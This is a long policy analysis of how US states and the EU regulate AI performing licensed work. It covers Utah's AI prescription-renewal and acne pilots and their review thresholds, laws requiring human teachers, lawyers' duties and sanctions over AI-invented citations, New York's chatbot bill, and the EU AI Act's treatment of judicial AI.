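The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports no serious incidents after about three months and rates the disagreements between the AI and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible vulnerabilities. The office doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Testing safety before benefits is reasonable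 for a medical product, but the state can't yet compare any harm from the pilot with the missed doses it is supposed to prevent.

### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that each refill requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who renew without one can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

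Doctronic had argued nearly the opposite in its application, saying that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient or by asking a standard set of questions. Both are probably right, since the board was describing what a refill should involve and the company was describing what it often does. If so, the cursory review that doctors already give these requests made it easier to argue for removing the doctor, and any profession that lets a reserved task become a formality weakens its case for keeping it in the same way.

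The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the two agencies wrote that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician reviewed every refill decision. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and suggested that its letter should have come out of a public meeting. Their main argument applies only to the first phase. The pilot is meant to test whether the state can do without that review, so the review can't be what makes the later phases safe.

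*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a March 2026 commentary in JAMA Health Forum by Michelle Mello of Stanford and others, raised a different worry. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients to come in, and then check on other things. Even a perfectly accurate renewal system would remove that opportunity. The commentary also criticised the lack of any planned independent evaluation and Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability.

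Some of this criticism seems to have worked. Besides starting the outside evaluation, the state had the terms of service changed to clarify liability and now lists Mello among its healthcare AI advisers. The board has a working group that reviews proposals with the office. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, wrote to the board in June urging it to press for physician oversight.

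### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah allowed Nolla Health's AI app to diagnose acne in adults and write the first prescription, which is harder than renewing one. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The AI then scores the severity and chooses among eight creams and gels. The protocol excludes pregnant patients, severe cases and any drug taken by mouth.

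Two independent Utah physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage before it reaches a pharmacy, according to the state's FAQ. Reports disagree about whether a doctor is involved. The headline of TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) described prescriptions "without direct human oversight", while the article mentioned doctors reviewing the first 100. The contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires the company to follow its safety protocol for 12 months from launch.

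ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports the company's plan for the later stages of its pilot. After the first 100 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor checks each one afterwards, at least weekly, until the pilot reaches 500 patients. Doctors then review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks respectively, so sampling could begin about three months after launch.

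A third company, Legion Health, has a pilot for renewing psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* gives its thresholds, which are stricter.

| Pilot | Doctor approves first | Doctor checks every case afterwards | Later checks | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | 250 prescriptions in each drug group (originally 250 patients in all) | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the contract |
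| Legion, psychiatric renewals | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Ongoing sampling | Over 98%, then 99% |
| Nolla, acne | 100 patients, two doctors each | Until 500 patients | 10% a month | 95% |

Doctronic's 91% would fail both Nolla's and Legion's tests, and its 97% would pass only Nolla's. The definition of agreement may therefore matter as much as the threshold, and companies have an obvious incentive to count a second doctor's approval as agreement.

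Sampling also matters commercially. Nolla charges $4.99 a month. If a doctor costs $150 an hour and spends two minutes on a case, having two doctors check each prescription costs $10, or about two months of subscription. If one doctor checks a tenth of cases, the average cost falls to 50 cents. The company can presumably absorb $10 per prescription for 100 patients, but the business depends on the state approving the later stages.

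The acne contract is stricter about responsibility than Doctronic's. The company can't disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service, and must send those terms to the state before launch. According to the FAQ, companies must also have insurance that covers AI errors, or insure themselves. Every prescription still goes out under a human doctor's licence, including those no doctor reads.

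### Licensing the function or the company

Utah's agreements have an initial term of at most 12 months, and the office may grant two extensions of up to a year each. After that, the legislature has to change the rule or let it apply again.

The AMA's October 2026 framework would authorise AI one clinical function at a time, as the evidence for each accumulates. An AI authorised to renew blood pressure drugs would need separate authorisation to renew antidepressants. The framework is a concession, given the position the AMA's delegates took in June.

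The Cicero Institute's model act would license the company instead. ALEC, an organisation that circulates model bills among mostly conservative state legislators, has posted a similar draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. Under it, a new company would start with a provisional licence in a sandbox and then move to a full statewide licence. The licence would specify a class and a level of autonomy, up to systems that diagnose and prescribe without a human supervising each case. The company would get a provider number and could receive state-funded payment. A doctor would serve as medical director and oversee the company's protocols.

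The draft also makes it hard to tighten the rules later. A regulation that materially restricts these companies would need six votes on a nine-member board and written findings that it was the least restrictive way to address a patient safety risk. Clinicians would hold four of the seats, so they could not pass a restriction alone, and any four members could block one. Companies licensed in one state could get licences in other states with similar rules, which would give them a reason to start in the most permissive state.

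Authorising AI for specific functions seems to fit the evidence better than licensing a company, because trials test individual tasks. A system that renews prescriptions safely may still be bad at diagnosing chest pain. But authorising each function would be slow, since a general-purpose AI can attempt thousands of them and someone would have to test each one. A company licence copies how states license doctors, who may legally do far more than any examination tested. This works tolerably for doctors partly because they usually know when a case is beyond their ability, and regulators cannot safely assume the same of software.

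Utah is considering several long-term models. Its slides include AI that works in partnership with a doctor, a framework based on clinical trials, and a licence like a physician's, in which an FDA evaluation would replace medical school and the state would then monitor the AI during a "digital residency". About 40 new pilot proposals are waiting for review, so the office may end up favouring whatever is quickest to administer.

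### Federal efforts to override state laws

Federal action may end some of the restrictive laws before these models can replace them. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aims to replace state AI laws with a single national framework (LexBlog, *New Year, New AI Rules*, 2026). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but this one directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asks Congress for legislation. Draft proposals to override state laws were still circulating in October 2026, including one from Anthropic that Politico published.

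If Congress did override state AI laws, some of the medical clauses would probably be more exposed than others. Arizona's law regulates how an insurer's medical director does their job, and states have regulated insurers and doctors for more than a century. Illinois's ban on AI therapy and California's rule on titles apply more directly to AI products, so a broad override would be more likely to reach them. Utah's pilots would need exceptions from the state's licensing rules either way, because those rules don't mention AI.

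### How a medical clause gives way

Utah made exceptions by contract, one company at a time, for a narrow, frequent and fairly low-risk task. No legislature decided in any of these cases that AI could replace doctors. Human review first happens before each prescription is issued, then afterward, and then only for a sample. At each step, the rule that only a licensed person may prescribe still applies to everyone else, and a doctor's name stays on the prescription.

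Checking a few hundred cases first is sensible, but that is too few to show that a harm is rare. If doctors review 250 renewals and find no dangerous ones, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 cases with no dangerous renewals, that upper limit falls to about 0.24%. This may be good enough for an acne cream, but two dangerous renewals in every 1,000 would be a lot for a blood thinner, and the pilot could pass all of its tests with that rate.

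Sampling finds such errors slowly. If the AI handles 10,000 renewals a month and ten are dangerous, a 5% sample will include one of them about every two months, and the reviewing doctor still has to notice it. The system depends much more on reports from patients and pharmacists, who can ask for a doctor at any point. Under Utah's rules for the newer pilots, a severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and the company must go back to having doctors review every prescription.

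To go back to reviewing every renewal, a company needs enough doctors. At two minutes per case, one part-time doctor can review 5% of 10,000 monthly renewals in about 17 hours. Reviewing all of them takes 333 hours, or about two full-time doctors, who would have to be available the next day. The company could instead pause the service until it hired them, but by then its patients might have no other doctor who renews their prescriptions. None of the published thresholds requires a company to keep that many reviewers in reserve.

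## Rules that require a human teacher

To plan for prescriptions that no doctor approves in advance, Utah had to agree not to enforce its licensing rules. A school that wants software to do most of its teaching may not need an exception, because most US state laws on AI and teachers regulate who may hold a teaching post but don't specify how much of the teaching that person must do.

Suppose a school puts 300 pupils in an algebra course and appoints one qualified teacher of record. Software explains the material, sets the questions, answers pupils and marks their work. If the teacher has 30 hours a week for the course, each pupil gets an average of six minutes a week. Teaching the same pupils in classes of 25 that all met at the same time would take twelve teachers.

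### Community colleges and universities

Since January 2026, Illinois has required anyone who teaches a community college course to meet the state's qualifications for faculty. *Public Act 104-0201* (Illinois General Assembly) also forbids a course to use AI "in lieu of a faculty member" as "the sole source of instruction", though faculty may use AI to augment a course. The House first passed a stricter version that barred AI in lieu of a primary instructor altogether, and a Senate amendment added the word "sole" (Illinois General Assembly, *HB1859*, 2025).

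That word probably means the rule allows the 300-student course. The college breaks the rule only if AI replaces the faculty member and provides all the instruction, so one lecture a week from a qualified teacher avoids a breach. A student could argue that the act refers to "the faculty member who teaches a course", and that someone who mostly watches a dashboard doesn't teach it, but the act doesn't define teaching.

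California's rule is weaker still. The first draft of AB 2370 would have barred AI from replacing community college faculty in instruction and in "regular interaction" with students, and allowed it only as a peripheral tool. That draft would have stopped the 300-student course. CalMatters' *AB 2370* (2024), a record of the bill's versions and votes, shows that legislators replaced all of this with a single requirement that the instructor of record be a person with the minimum qualifications. Nobody voted against the new version. Committee staff remarked that presumably only a person could earn the required degrees anyway. Government Technology's *CA to Bar Community Colleges from Replacing Profs With AI* pointed out that the bill did not restrict AI in grading and tutoring.

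In spring 2024, during contract negotiations, Boston University authorised its faculty to use AI in place of graduate students and teaching assistants, according to the California Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *SB 241* (2025). *SB 241* presents AB 2370 as the legislature's response to worries about this kind of replacement. The threat was to grading and tutoring, and Boston's professors would have remained the instructors of record. A California college could therefore replace its tutors and graders with AI without breaking the law, and similarly, a rule that protects a law partner's signature doesn't protect the trainee.

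California has since extended the rule to more jobs. SB 241 of 2025 covers community college librarians, counsellors and administrators, among others, and SB 928 of August 2026 covers faculty at California State University. Both expressly allow staff to use AI tools to serve students. A committee analysis in CalMatters' *SB 928* (2026) shows that the university will pay OpenAI $13 million a year for ChatGPT until 2029. Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* found few examples so far of the university trying to replace faculty with AI.

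### Public schools

California's AB 2148, signed on 30 June 2026, applies a similar idea to schools. From 1 January 2027, every public school employee, and every contractor performing services in a public school, must be a "natural person". Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026) overstates the law's effect. Software is not an employee and probably not a contractor, so the law may not stop a school from using it to teach.

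An earlier version would have affected the 300-pupil course more. According to CalMatters' *AB 2148* (2026), it would have protected educators from dismissal or discipline for refusing to use educational technology, and schools could have used such technology only if staff could easily turn it off at no cost. The algebra teacher could have switched off the software and left 300 pupils without a lesson. The arrangement would therefore have depended on the teacher's consent, though class size would not have been limited.

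Legislators dropped these provisions over concerns that included attendance systems, grading platforms and support for disabled pupils. The California Senate Committee on Education's *AB 2148* (2026) describes what remained as "primarily" a statement of legislative intent. The concerns were reasonable, since a teacher who could refuse any software could refuse to record attendance. But legislators could have kept the right to refuse teaching software and dropped it for attendance software.

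New Jersey's "Educators Before AI Act", introduced in September 2026 and awaiting action in the Assembly, would also require public school employees to be human. News 12 New Jersey's *NJ bill would prohibit AI from replacing teachers in public school classrooms* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, Heather Simmons, who wants safeguards in place before any school replaces a teacher. No school in the state has done so yet. The report also describes a private school about to open in Madison, where children in the first eight grades will learn through adaptive software with human "learning coaches". The bill wouldn't apply to private schools, and a public school using the same model could comply by employing the coaches.

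#### Laws that mention teaching itself

Idaho's legislature moved in the opposite direction from California's. As introduced, Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1227* (2026) had no clause on replacing teachers. The enacted version, Idaho Code's *Generative artificial intelligence in education framework*, requires the state's AI framework to ensure that no generative AI "replaces or eliminates a human teacher". This is the only enacted wording here that could protect the number of teachers. A school that cut its algebra teachers from twelve to one because of the software would seem to breach it. A breach would be harder to establish if eleven of them retired and the school hired nobody, and a new school that opened with one teacher wouldn't have eliminated anyone.

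The clause also works indirectly. The framework must follow it, and districts must then adopt policies that match the framework. The state board approved the framework in August 2026, but it still needs the legislature's consent and would apply before the 2027–28 school year (Idaho Education News' *State Board Roundup* (2026)).

Oklahoma's *SB 1734* (2026) requires an educator or authorised school employee to review AI outputs before anyone uses them in instruction, feedback or assessment, and it bars AI from being the primary basis for grades. If the algebra software produces 40 explanations, questions and marks per pupil each day, the teacher has 12,000 outputs to review, which would take 33 hours a day at ten seconds each.

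The 300-pupil course clearly breaks Oklahoma's law, but so does almost any chatbot that answers a child in real time, even in a class of ten. Yet lawmakers evidently expected schools to use such tools, because the law requires student-facing AI to be age-appropriate and lets parents opt their children out. Schools will probably resolve this conflict by approving the tool once and treating its answers as reviewed. If regulators accept that, the law's strict review requirement will work in practice much like a doctor's approval of a protocol in Utah.

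New York's two bills followed a plan by Salamanca, a rural district, to put a humanoid robot and an avatar teaching assistant in its high school. The district paused the plan in July 2026, according to *Western New York School District Hits Pause on Robot Teacher Amid Scrutiny* (Manno, 2026). The Senate bill, S.10671, *An Act to amend the education law, in relation to humanoid robots* (New York State Senate, 2026), would bar robots from leading a class, tutoring, grading and anything else that certified staff ordinarily do in providing instruction. But the ban covers only physical robots designed or marketed to simulate a human, so it would allow the algebra software on a laptop but not in such a robot. The bill's title mentions avatars, but its definitions leave them out.

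The Assembly's A.11662 would cover AI teaching on a laptop. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the education law, in relation to human-led instruction* (2026) would forbid schools, including private ones, to use AI as the "primary instructor" and allow it only as a supplement under a certified educator's direct supervision. There is no set way to measure "primary", as with "prevalence" in Italy's law, but software that explains, questions and marks for 300 pupils would count as the primary instructor under almost any test. Direct supervision is easier to check, since one person can't directly supervise twelve rooms at once.

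| Rule | Status | One qualified teacher for 300 pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, community colleges | In force since January 2026 | No breach if the teacher gives some instruction |
| California, community colleges and State University | Enacted 2024–2026 | No breach |
| California AB 2148, public schools | Takes effect January 2027 | No breach |
| New Jersey, public schools | Bill, introduced September 2026 | No breach |
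| Idaho, public schools | Enacted; framework awaits the legislature | Probably a breach if existing teachers lose their posts |
| Oklahoma, public schools | Enacted; district policies due before 2027–28 | Breach |
| New York S.10671 | Bill, referred to committee in July 2026 | No breach unless the software is in a robot |
| New York A.11662 | Bill, referred to committee in July 2026 | Breach |

### Older rules that limit the numbers

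Most of these clauses, like the review rule in the staffing example, reserve a post for a human but don't set how many posts there must be. Class-size rules do set a number. Florida's constitution caps core high school classes at 25 pupils per teacher, so 300 pupils in classrooms need twelve teachers, whatever the software can do. The cap dates from 2002 and wasn't written with AI in mind. A school might still avoid it by moving the course online, because the cap covers teachers in classrooms.

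Federal student aid rules for online college courses are stricter than the Illinois act. A course without regular and substantive interaction between students and a qualified instructor counts as correspondence study, which restricts students' aid. A college that offers too much correspondence study can lose its eligibility. Chatting with software doesn't meet the interaction requirement. One instructor could meet it for 300 students by teaching live online and holding scheduled question sessions, but being listed as the instructor would not be enough.

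Union contracts can also limit class sizes and teaching loads. The parties renegotiate them every few years, so contracts can adapt to new software sooner than statutes can. But a union's bargaining power depends on the employer needing its members, and Boston University's memo suggests how AI could reduce that need during a dispute.

### Which teaching tasks AI does

A teacher explains, sets practice, marks, motivates pupils, keeps order, looks after children who are struggling, and talks to parents. AI is already involved in the first three. News From The States' *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble* (2026) cites a Center for Democracy & Technology survey in which 85% of teachers had used AI in the 2024–25 school year. A Gallup poll for the same year found that 60% had. Those who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week. Teachers interviewed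 in Good Morning America's *'I use AI for nearly everything'* (2026) mentioned using it for lesson plans, study guides, organising data and feedback on assignments.

Trials of AI tutoring have mostly tested explaining and practice, and in nearly all of them adults did a teacher's other tasks. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, who practised maths after their teacher had gone over the topic. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on an exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints written by teachers instead of answers raised practice scores by 127%, but those students did only about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

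Other trials found gains. In a Harvard physics course, 194 students learned about twice as much from an AI tutor at home as in an active-learning class, although the course staff had written the solutions the tutor worked from, and Harvard students readily do their homework. A World Bank trial in Nigeria found a gain of 0.31 standard deviations after six weeks of after-school sessions with a GPT-4 chatbot. Teachers ran the sessions, and the comparison group had no extra sessions, so part of the gain may come from the additional hours.

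A 2025 trial by Google and the British company Eedi comes closest to Oklahoma's rule. Human tutors checked every message that Google's LearnLM model drafted before a pupil saw it, and approved about three-quarters with little or no editing. Tutors can therefore review every message in a text chat when they have a handful of pupils. Pupils taught this way were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve the first problem on the next topic than pupils taught by human tutors alone. The trial had only 165 pupils. It also had no group taught by unsupervised AI, so it can't show what the checking added.

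These models are old now, and newer ones probably explain better. It is less clear that they would get a bored 13-year-old to open the laptop. In a Center for Democracy & Technology survey, half of the students felt that classroom AI had weakened their bond with teachers, according to News From The States.

### Schools where software gives the lessons

Alpha School, a private chain that began in Austin, Texas, has software deliver about two hours of academic lessons a day. Adults called guides motivate the pupils and run afternoon workshops, but don't teach the academic subjects. Alpha advertises that its pupils learn about twice as fast as usual, based on their scores on a standard test. Parents in Austin pay around $40,000 a year, and their children would probably do well in many schools, so a comparison with national norms can't isolate the effect of the software.

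Every guide is a natural person, so this schooling model would satisfy a rule like AB 2148. It also keeps plenty of adults, unlike the 300-pupil course. But the guides no longer do the tasks that a teaching qualification mainly certifies. They still motivate pupils, keep order and provide care.

Regulators have had more influence through their ordinary power to approve schools. Unbound Academy, an online charter school with a similar model, needed approval because it relied on public funding. Arizona's charter board approved it in December 2024. Pennsylvania's education department rejected a related application the next month, in part because it considered the AI teaching model untested. Neither state needed a human-teacher rule to reach its decision, and Pennsylvania's objection could cease to apply if good evidence for the model appeared.

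### Reasons that don't depend on test scores

Troy Swanson, a librarian and union official who supported the Illinois act, argues for human teachers in AAUP's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* without relying on exam results. Faculty are often the first to notice that a student has stopped attending or seems withdrawn, and to ask what is wrong. A credit is also a qualified person's judgement that a student has learned something, and employers and universities rely on that judgement. Shelley Mayer, who sponsored New York's S.10671, also wants human teachers because children may struggle to tell real relationships from simulated ones (The Post-Journal's *Bans on robot teachers introduced* (2026)).

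These are good reasons for having adults who know their students, and they would still be good reasons if software taught algebra better than any human. But they support much more than the laws require. A teacher with six minutes a week per pupil won't notice who has become withdrawn, and may have less information about them than the software, which records every late submission. If software in effect decides who earns a credit, putting a professor's name on the course doesn't make that decision a professional judgement. Swanson worries that budget pressure will push colleges to replace adjuncts with AI platforms, and the Illinois act allows a college to do most of that as long as it keeps one qualified person on each course.

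The main reply to these arguments is that many pupils don't have the kind of teacher they describe. The Learning Policy Institute estimated in 2025 that about one in eight American teaching posts was vacant or held by someone not fully certified. For a rural school with no physics teacher, the alternative to software may be a substitute who can't teach physics, or no physics course. The clauses handle this badly in different ways. AB 2148 would accept any human employee, qualified or not, though other California rules cover credentials. The Illinois act would stop a college from running a course if it couldn't find a qualified instructor, however good the software was.

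But shortages depend partly on pay, and once software can cover a vacancy, a district has less reason to raise the salary. A rule could allow software-led courses only where a school had advertised the post at a competitive salary and found nobody qualified, and could require the school to keep advertising. It could also require an adult in the room and limit the class size. The physics course would then go ahead, with an adult there to notice if pupils stopped turning up.

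## Rules for legal advice and for judges

Many people with a legal problem can't afford a lawyer, but every American state bars anyone without a law licence from practising law, though the states define practice loosely. A company may generally sell a blank will form, but if its staff advise a customer on what to write in it, they are probably practising law without a licence. If an AI system asks the customer twenty questions and then writes the will, it comes much closer to giving advice than a blank form does, although nobody at the company has spoken to the customer.

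English law reserves less work for lawyers. The Legal Services Act 2007 lists six reserved activities, including conducting litigation and appearing in court, and anyone may sell legal advice outside that list. A company can therefore offer an AI legal adviser without a lawyer, but it needs one if the AI will run a court case.

### Supervision and signature

American lawyers may use AI on much the same terms as they use paralegals. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow, make lawyers responsible for supervising non-lawyers' work. In 2012 the association changed "assistants" to "assistance" in the title of that rule, so that the rule would cover outside services as well as employees.

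The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024 applies these duties to generative AI. A lawyer must understand the tool's limits, protect clients' confidential information, and not rely on AI alone for tasks that call for professional judgement. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not check every one if they have compared the tool's summaries of a smaller set with their own reading and found them accurate. This is close to Utah's later phases for prescriptions, in which doctors review only a sample.

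The opinion also says that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they actually spend, so a lawyer who spends three hours checking a brief that would have taken thirty hours without AI can bill for only three. Unlike Italy's prevalence clause, it sets no minimum human share of the work.

ABA opinions are advisory, and state courts and bars make the binding rules. Some courts have added a narrow duty to verify citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it. Lawyers who sign federal court papers are already responsible for their contents.

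### Sanctions for invented citations

Language models sometimes invent precedents with plausible names and page numbers, but anyone with access to a legal database can find out within a minute that they don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. His database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American.

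Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, including 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Many ended in a warning. Courts or bars imposed a professional sanction in 116 entries, and 158 entries record a payment, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204, in Oregon. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It added that lighter sanctions might have been enough if they had admitted using AI and apologised when they first corrected their filing.

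Courts are more lenient with people who represent themselves. In the database's American entries from late April and early May 2026, courts ordered about half of the lawyers to pay something, but none of the self-represented litigants. A lawyer's signature therefore still has consequences, and a court that finds an invented case can penalize the lawyer without knowing how long they spent reviewing the draft.

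It is less clear that the sanctions make lawyers check their citations. The count keeps rising, but so does the use of AI, and nobody knows how many filings contain unnoticed errors. Suppose a lawyer files 100 AI-drafted briefs a year, and checking the citations in each takes half an hour, worth $150. Checking them all costs $15,000 a year. If 2% of the drafts contain an invented case and someone notices half of those, a lawyer who never checks gets caught once a year and is fined perhaps $3,000. The fine alone doesn't make checking worthwhile, although the risk of suspension and of losing clients probably does. If only one draft in 1,000 contained an invented case, the same lawyer would get caught about once in twenty years.

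Software can also do most of this check. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and a lawyer who runs one on every brief protects the client well without reading the cases. The lawyer who signs the brief is then certifying a check that software did.

Errors of substance are harder to catch, because a quick search won't show that a brief has wrongly described a real case. Somebody has to read the case. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist. The cases were real, but he removed only the quotation marks and left the inaccurate account of them in place. He chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which already had rules on using AI and had trained over 200 staff. He had to pay $2,500 himself, and the firm was not sanctioned.

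In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute and signed it with almost no review, but took responsibility for its errors anyway. The judge may well have been right to put more blame on the lawyers who wrote the brief. But the decision also suggests that a lawyer who signs a document without time to read it may face no more than a finding against them.

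### Law firms built around AI

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales authorised Garfield AI, the first firm it had approved to provide legal services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Its software writes to the debtor and prepares the court documents. Prices started at £2 for a simple reminder letter.

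The regulator asked how the firm would check quality, keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. It also required the software to get the client's approval before taking each step. Because language models invent cases, the software may not propose case law. Named solicitors are accountable for what the software produces, and the firm must carry the same insurance as any other law firm.

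The client approves each output, and the solicitor is responsible for the system. At launch, co-founder Philip Young, a former litigation lawyer, planned to check everything himself at first and only a sample later. The prices are too low for much more than sampling. If a solicitor's time costs £100 an hour, the £2 price of a letter covers 72 seconds of it, while reading one letter in twenty for five minutes costs about 42p per letter.

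Small debts suit this arrangement because the facts are few and the client knows whether the debtor paid. The client is less likely to know whether the deadline for suing has passed. The debtor doesn't approve anything and may not respond to the claim. If so, court staff have to protect the debtor, but in the Los Angeles study of default judgments they let defective claims through.

Where American states have relaxed their rules on legal services, they have mostly changed who may own a law firm, not who may practise. Arizona has allowed non-lawyers to own firms since 2021, so an AI company can employ the lawyers who supervise its software. The AI company Eudia opened a firm there in 2025. Utah has gone further, and since 2020 has let approved companies offer some legal services through non-lawyers or software in a regulatory sandbox. Workman (2026), in *Automating Licensed Professions*, reports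 that Tennessee's supreme court has asked for public comment on regulatory reform. The request doesn't mention AI, but Workman expects AI to increase the pressure for cheaper services and looser licensing.

### Asking a chatbot directly

These rules apply to lawyers and the companies that sell legal services. A tenant breaks no rule by asking a general-purpose chatbot whether the landlord may keep the deposit. The tenant can also file court papers that the chatbot drafted, because people may represent themselves.

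Many people already use AI this way. In January 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. Charlotin's database offers partial evidence of legal use, with 885 of its 1,492 American entries, or 59%, involving people without a lawyer. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), finds this unsurprising in a country where most people can't afford one.

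The rules therefore protect people unequally. Clients who pay a lawyer get an AI draft that the lawyer has checked, while people who can't pay get only the draft, often from a free product, and have to spot any court cases the AI invented without legal training.

#### New York's S7263

New York legislators tried to close this route. The original bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), barred chatbot operators from letting their chatbots give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The bill covered law, medicine and a long list of other professions. People could sue for their losses, and operators could not escape liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine.

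The bill's sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, presented it as a rule against impersonation. A person who poses as a doctor commits a crime, and Gonzalez wanted the same standard for a chatbot that claims a licence. The New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), from its committee on AI, backed the bill but asked for a narrower one. The committee worried about applying a single rule to law, optometry, land surveying and interior design, and suggested starting where health, safety or constitutional rights are most at stake.

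Critics objected that the text covered much more than impersonation. The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* warned that the bill could apply to a chatbot that never claimed to be a lawyer, and even to a lawyer's own use of AI. The worry about lawyers seems overstated, since a paralegal who drafts for a lawyer doesn't practise law without a licence, but the text had no explicit exemption for lawyers' use of AI. Londoño (2026), in *New York's Wrong State of Mind for AI*, argued that the bill would hurt people on low incomes most and seemed designed to protect professionals' pay.

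The bill did threaten access to legal advice. Lazzarotti (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Replace Lawyers*, advised companies to restrict or redirect sensitive questions if it passed. A chatbot would then have suggested that the tenant with the deposit problem hire a lawyer, who might cost more than the deposit.

In May 2026 the New York State Senate amended the bill so that it would forbid operators only from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed practitioner, real or fictitious. The amendment removed the right to sue that Gonzalez had argued for in March, so only the attorney general could enforce the bill, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A disclaimer still wouldn't excuse impersonation, but an operator wouldn't be liable if a user had deliberately bypassed its safeguards.

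The original text reserved advice for licensed people, while the amended one mostly protects their titles, as California does for health professionals. Under the amended text, a chatbot that says it is an AI could give the tenant all the advice a lawyer would. Even this version has stalled in the Senate Rules Committee, where LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows it has been since 5 June. It lapses if the legislature doesn't pass it before the two-year session ends in December.

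New York did enact a different chatbot law in October 2026. It bans a dozen "unsafe" features when companion chatbots talk to people under 18, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

### Judges and the EU's high-risk category

Litigants can do without a lawyer but not a judge, because only a court can issue a binding judgment. Recital 61 of the EU's AI Act allows AI to support judges' decision-making power but adds that it "should not replace it" and that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but don't create duties. The Act's binding provisions classify AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular set of facts. The high-risk category also includes systems intended for similar use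 by bodies that resolve disputes outside court, if the outcomes have legal effects.

High-risk status doesn't ban a system. It only triggers the Act's oversight duties, so a court could lawfully use AI to draft every judgment.

The Act leaves out purely ancillary work such as anonymising judgments. It also exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, including those that do a narrow procedural task, a preparatory task, or improve work a person has already finished. The European Commission has published worked examples of where the lines run:

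| What the system does | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or its reasoning | High-risk |
| Reads the facts of a case, selects precedents and suggests how they apply | High-risk, no exemption |
| Searches case law by keyword or area of law | Not high-risk |
| Transcribes a hearing | Not high-risk |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence without evaluating it | Not high-risk |
| Compares the judge's finished draft with the file and lists points it doesn't address | Exempt |

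Under this test, a search engine that returns family maintenance cases when a judge types "family maintenance" only finds documents, but a system that picks cases to fit a particular family's circumstances has started to apply the law. The Commission also assesses combined systems as a whole, so a provider can't avoid high-risk classification by splitting a drafting system into modules that look harmless. Software that groups similar claims could be exempt by itself, but becomes high-risk as part of a system that also proposes text for the decision.

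The chronology is the weakest of these examples. The Commission treats it as organising the evidence, provided the software doesn't analyse the evidence or draw conclusions. But a chronology raises the same problem as a summary of the evidence, because the software has to choose what to leave out.

#### Judges as overseers

Judges may not be able to oversee AI alone, even with their legal training, independence and authority to reject any suggestion. In *Judges-in-the-loop*, Banks (2026) considers judges' professional duties, skills, motivations and biases, and finds that reviewing each output and deciding whether to follow or override it is too big a task for them alone. Banks proposes another way to involve them. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends dedicated oversight bodies, because judges may lack full control over the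 systems they use.

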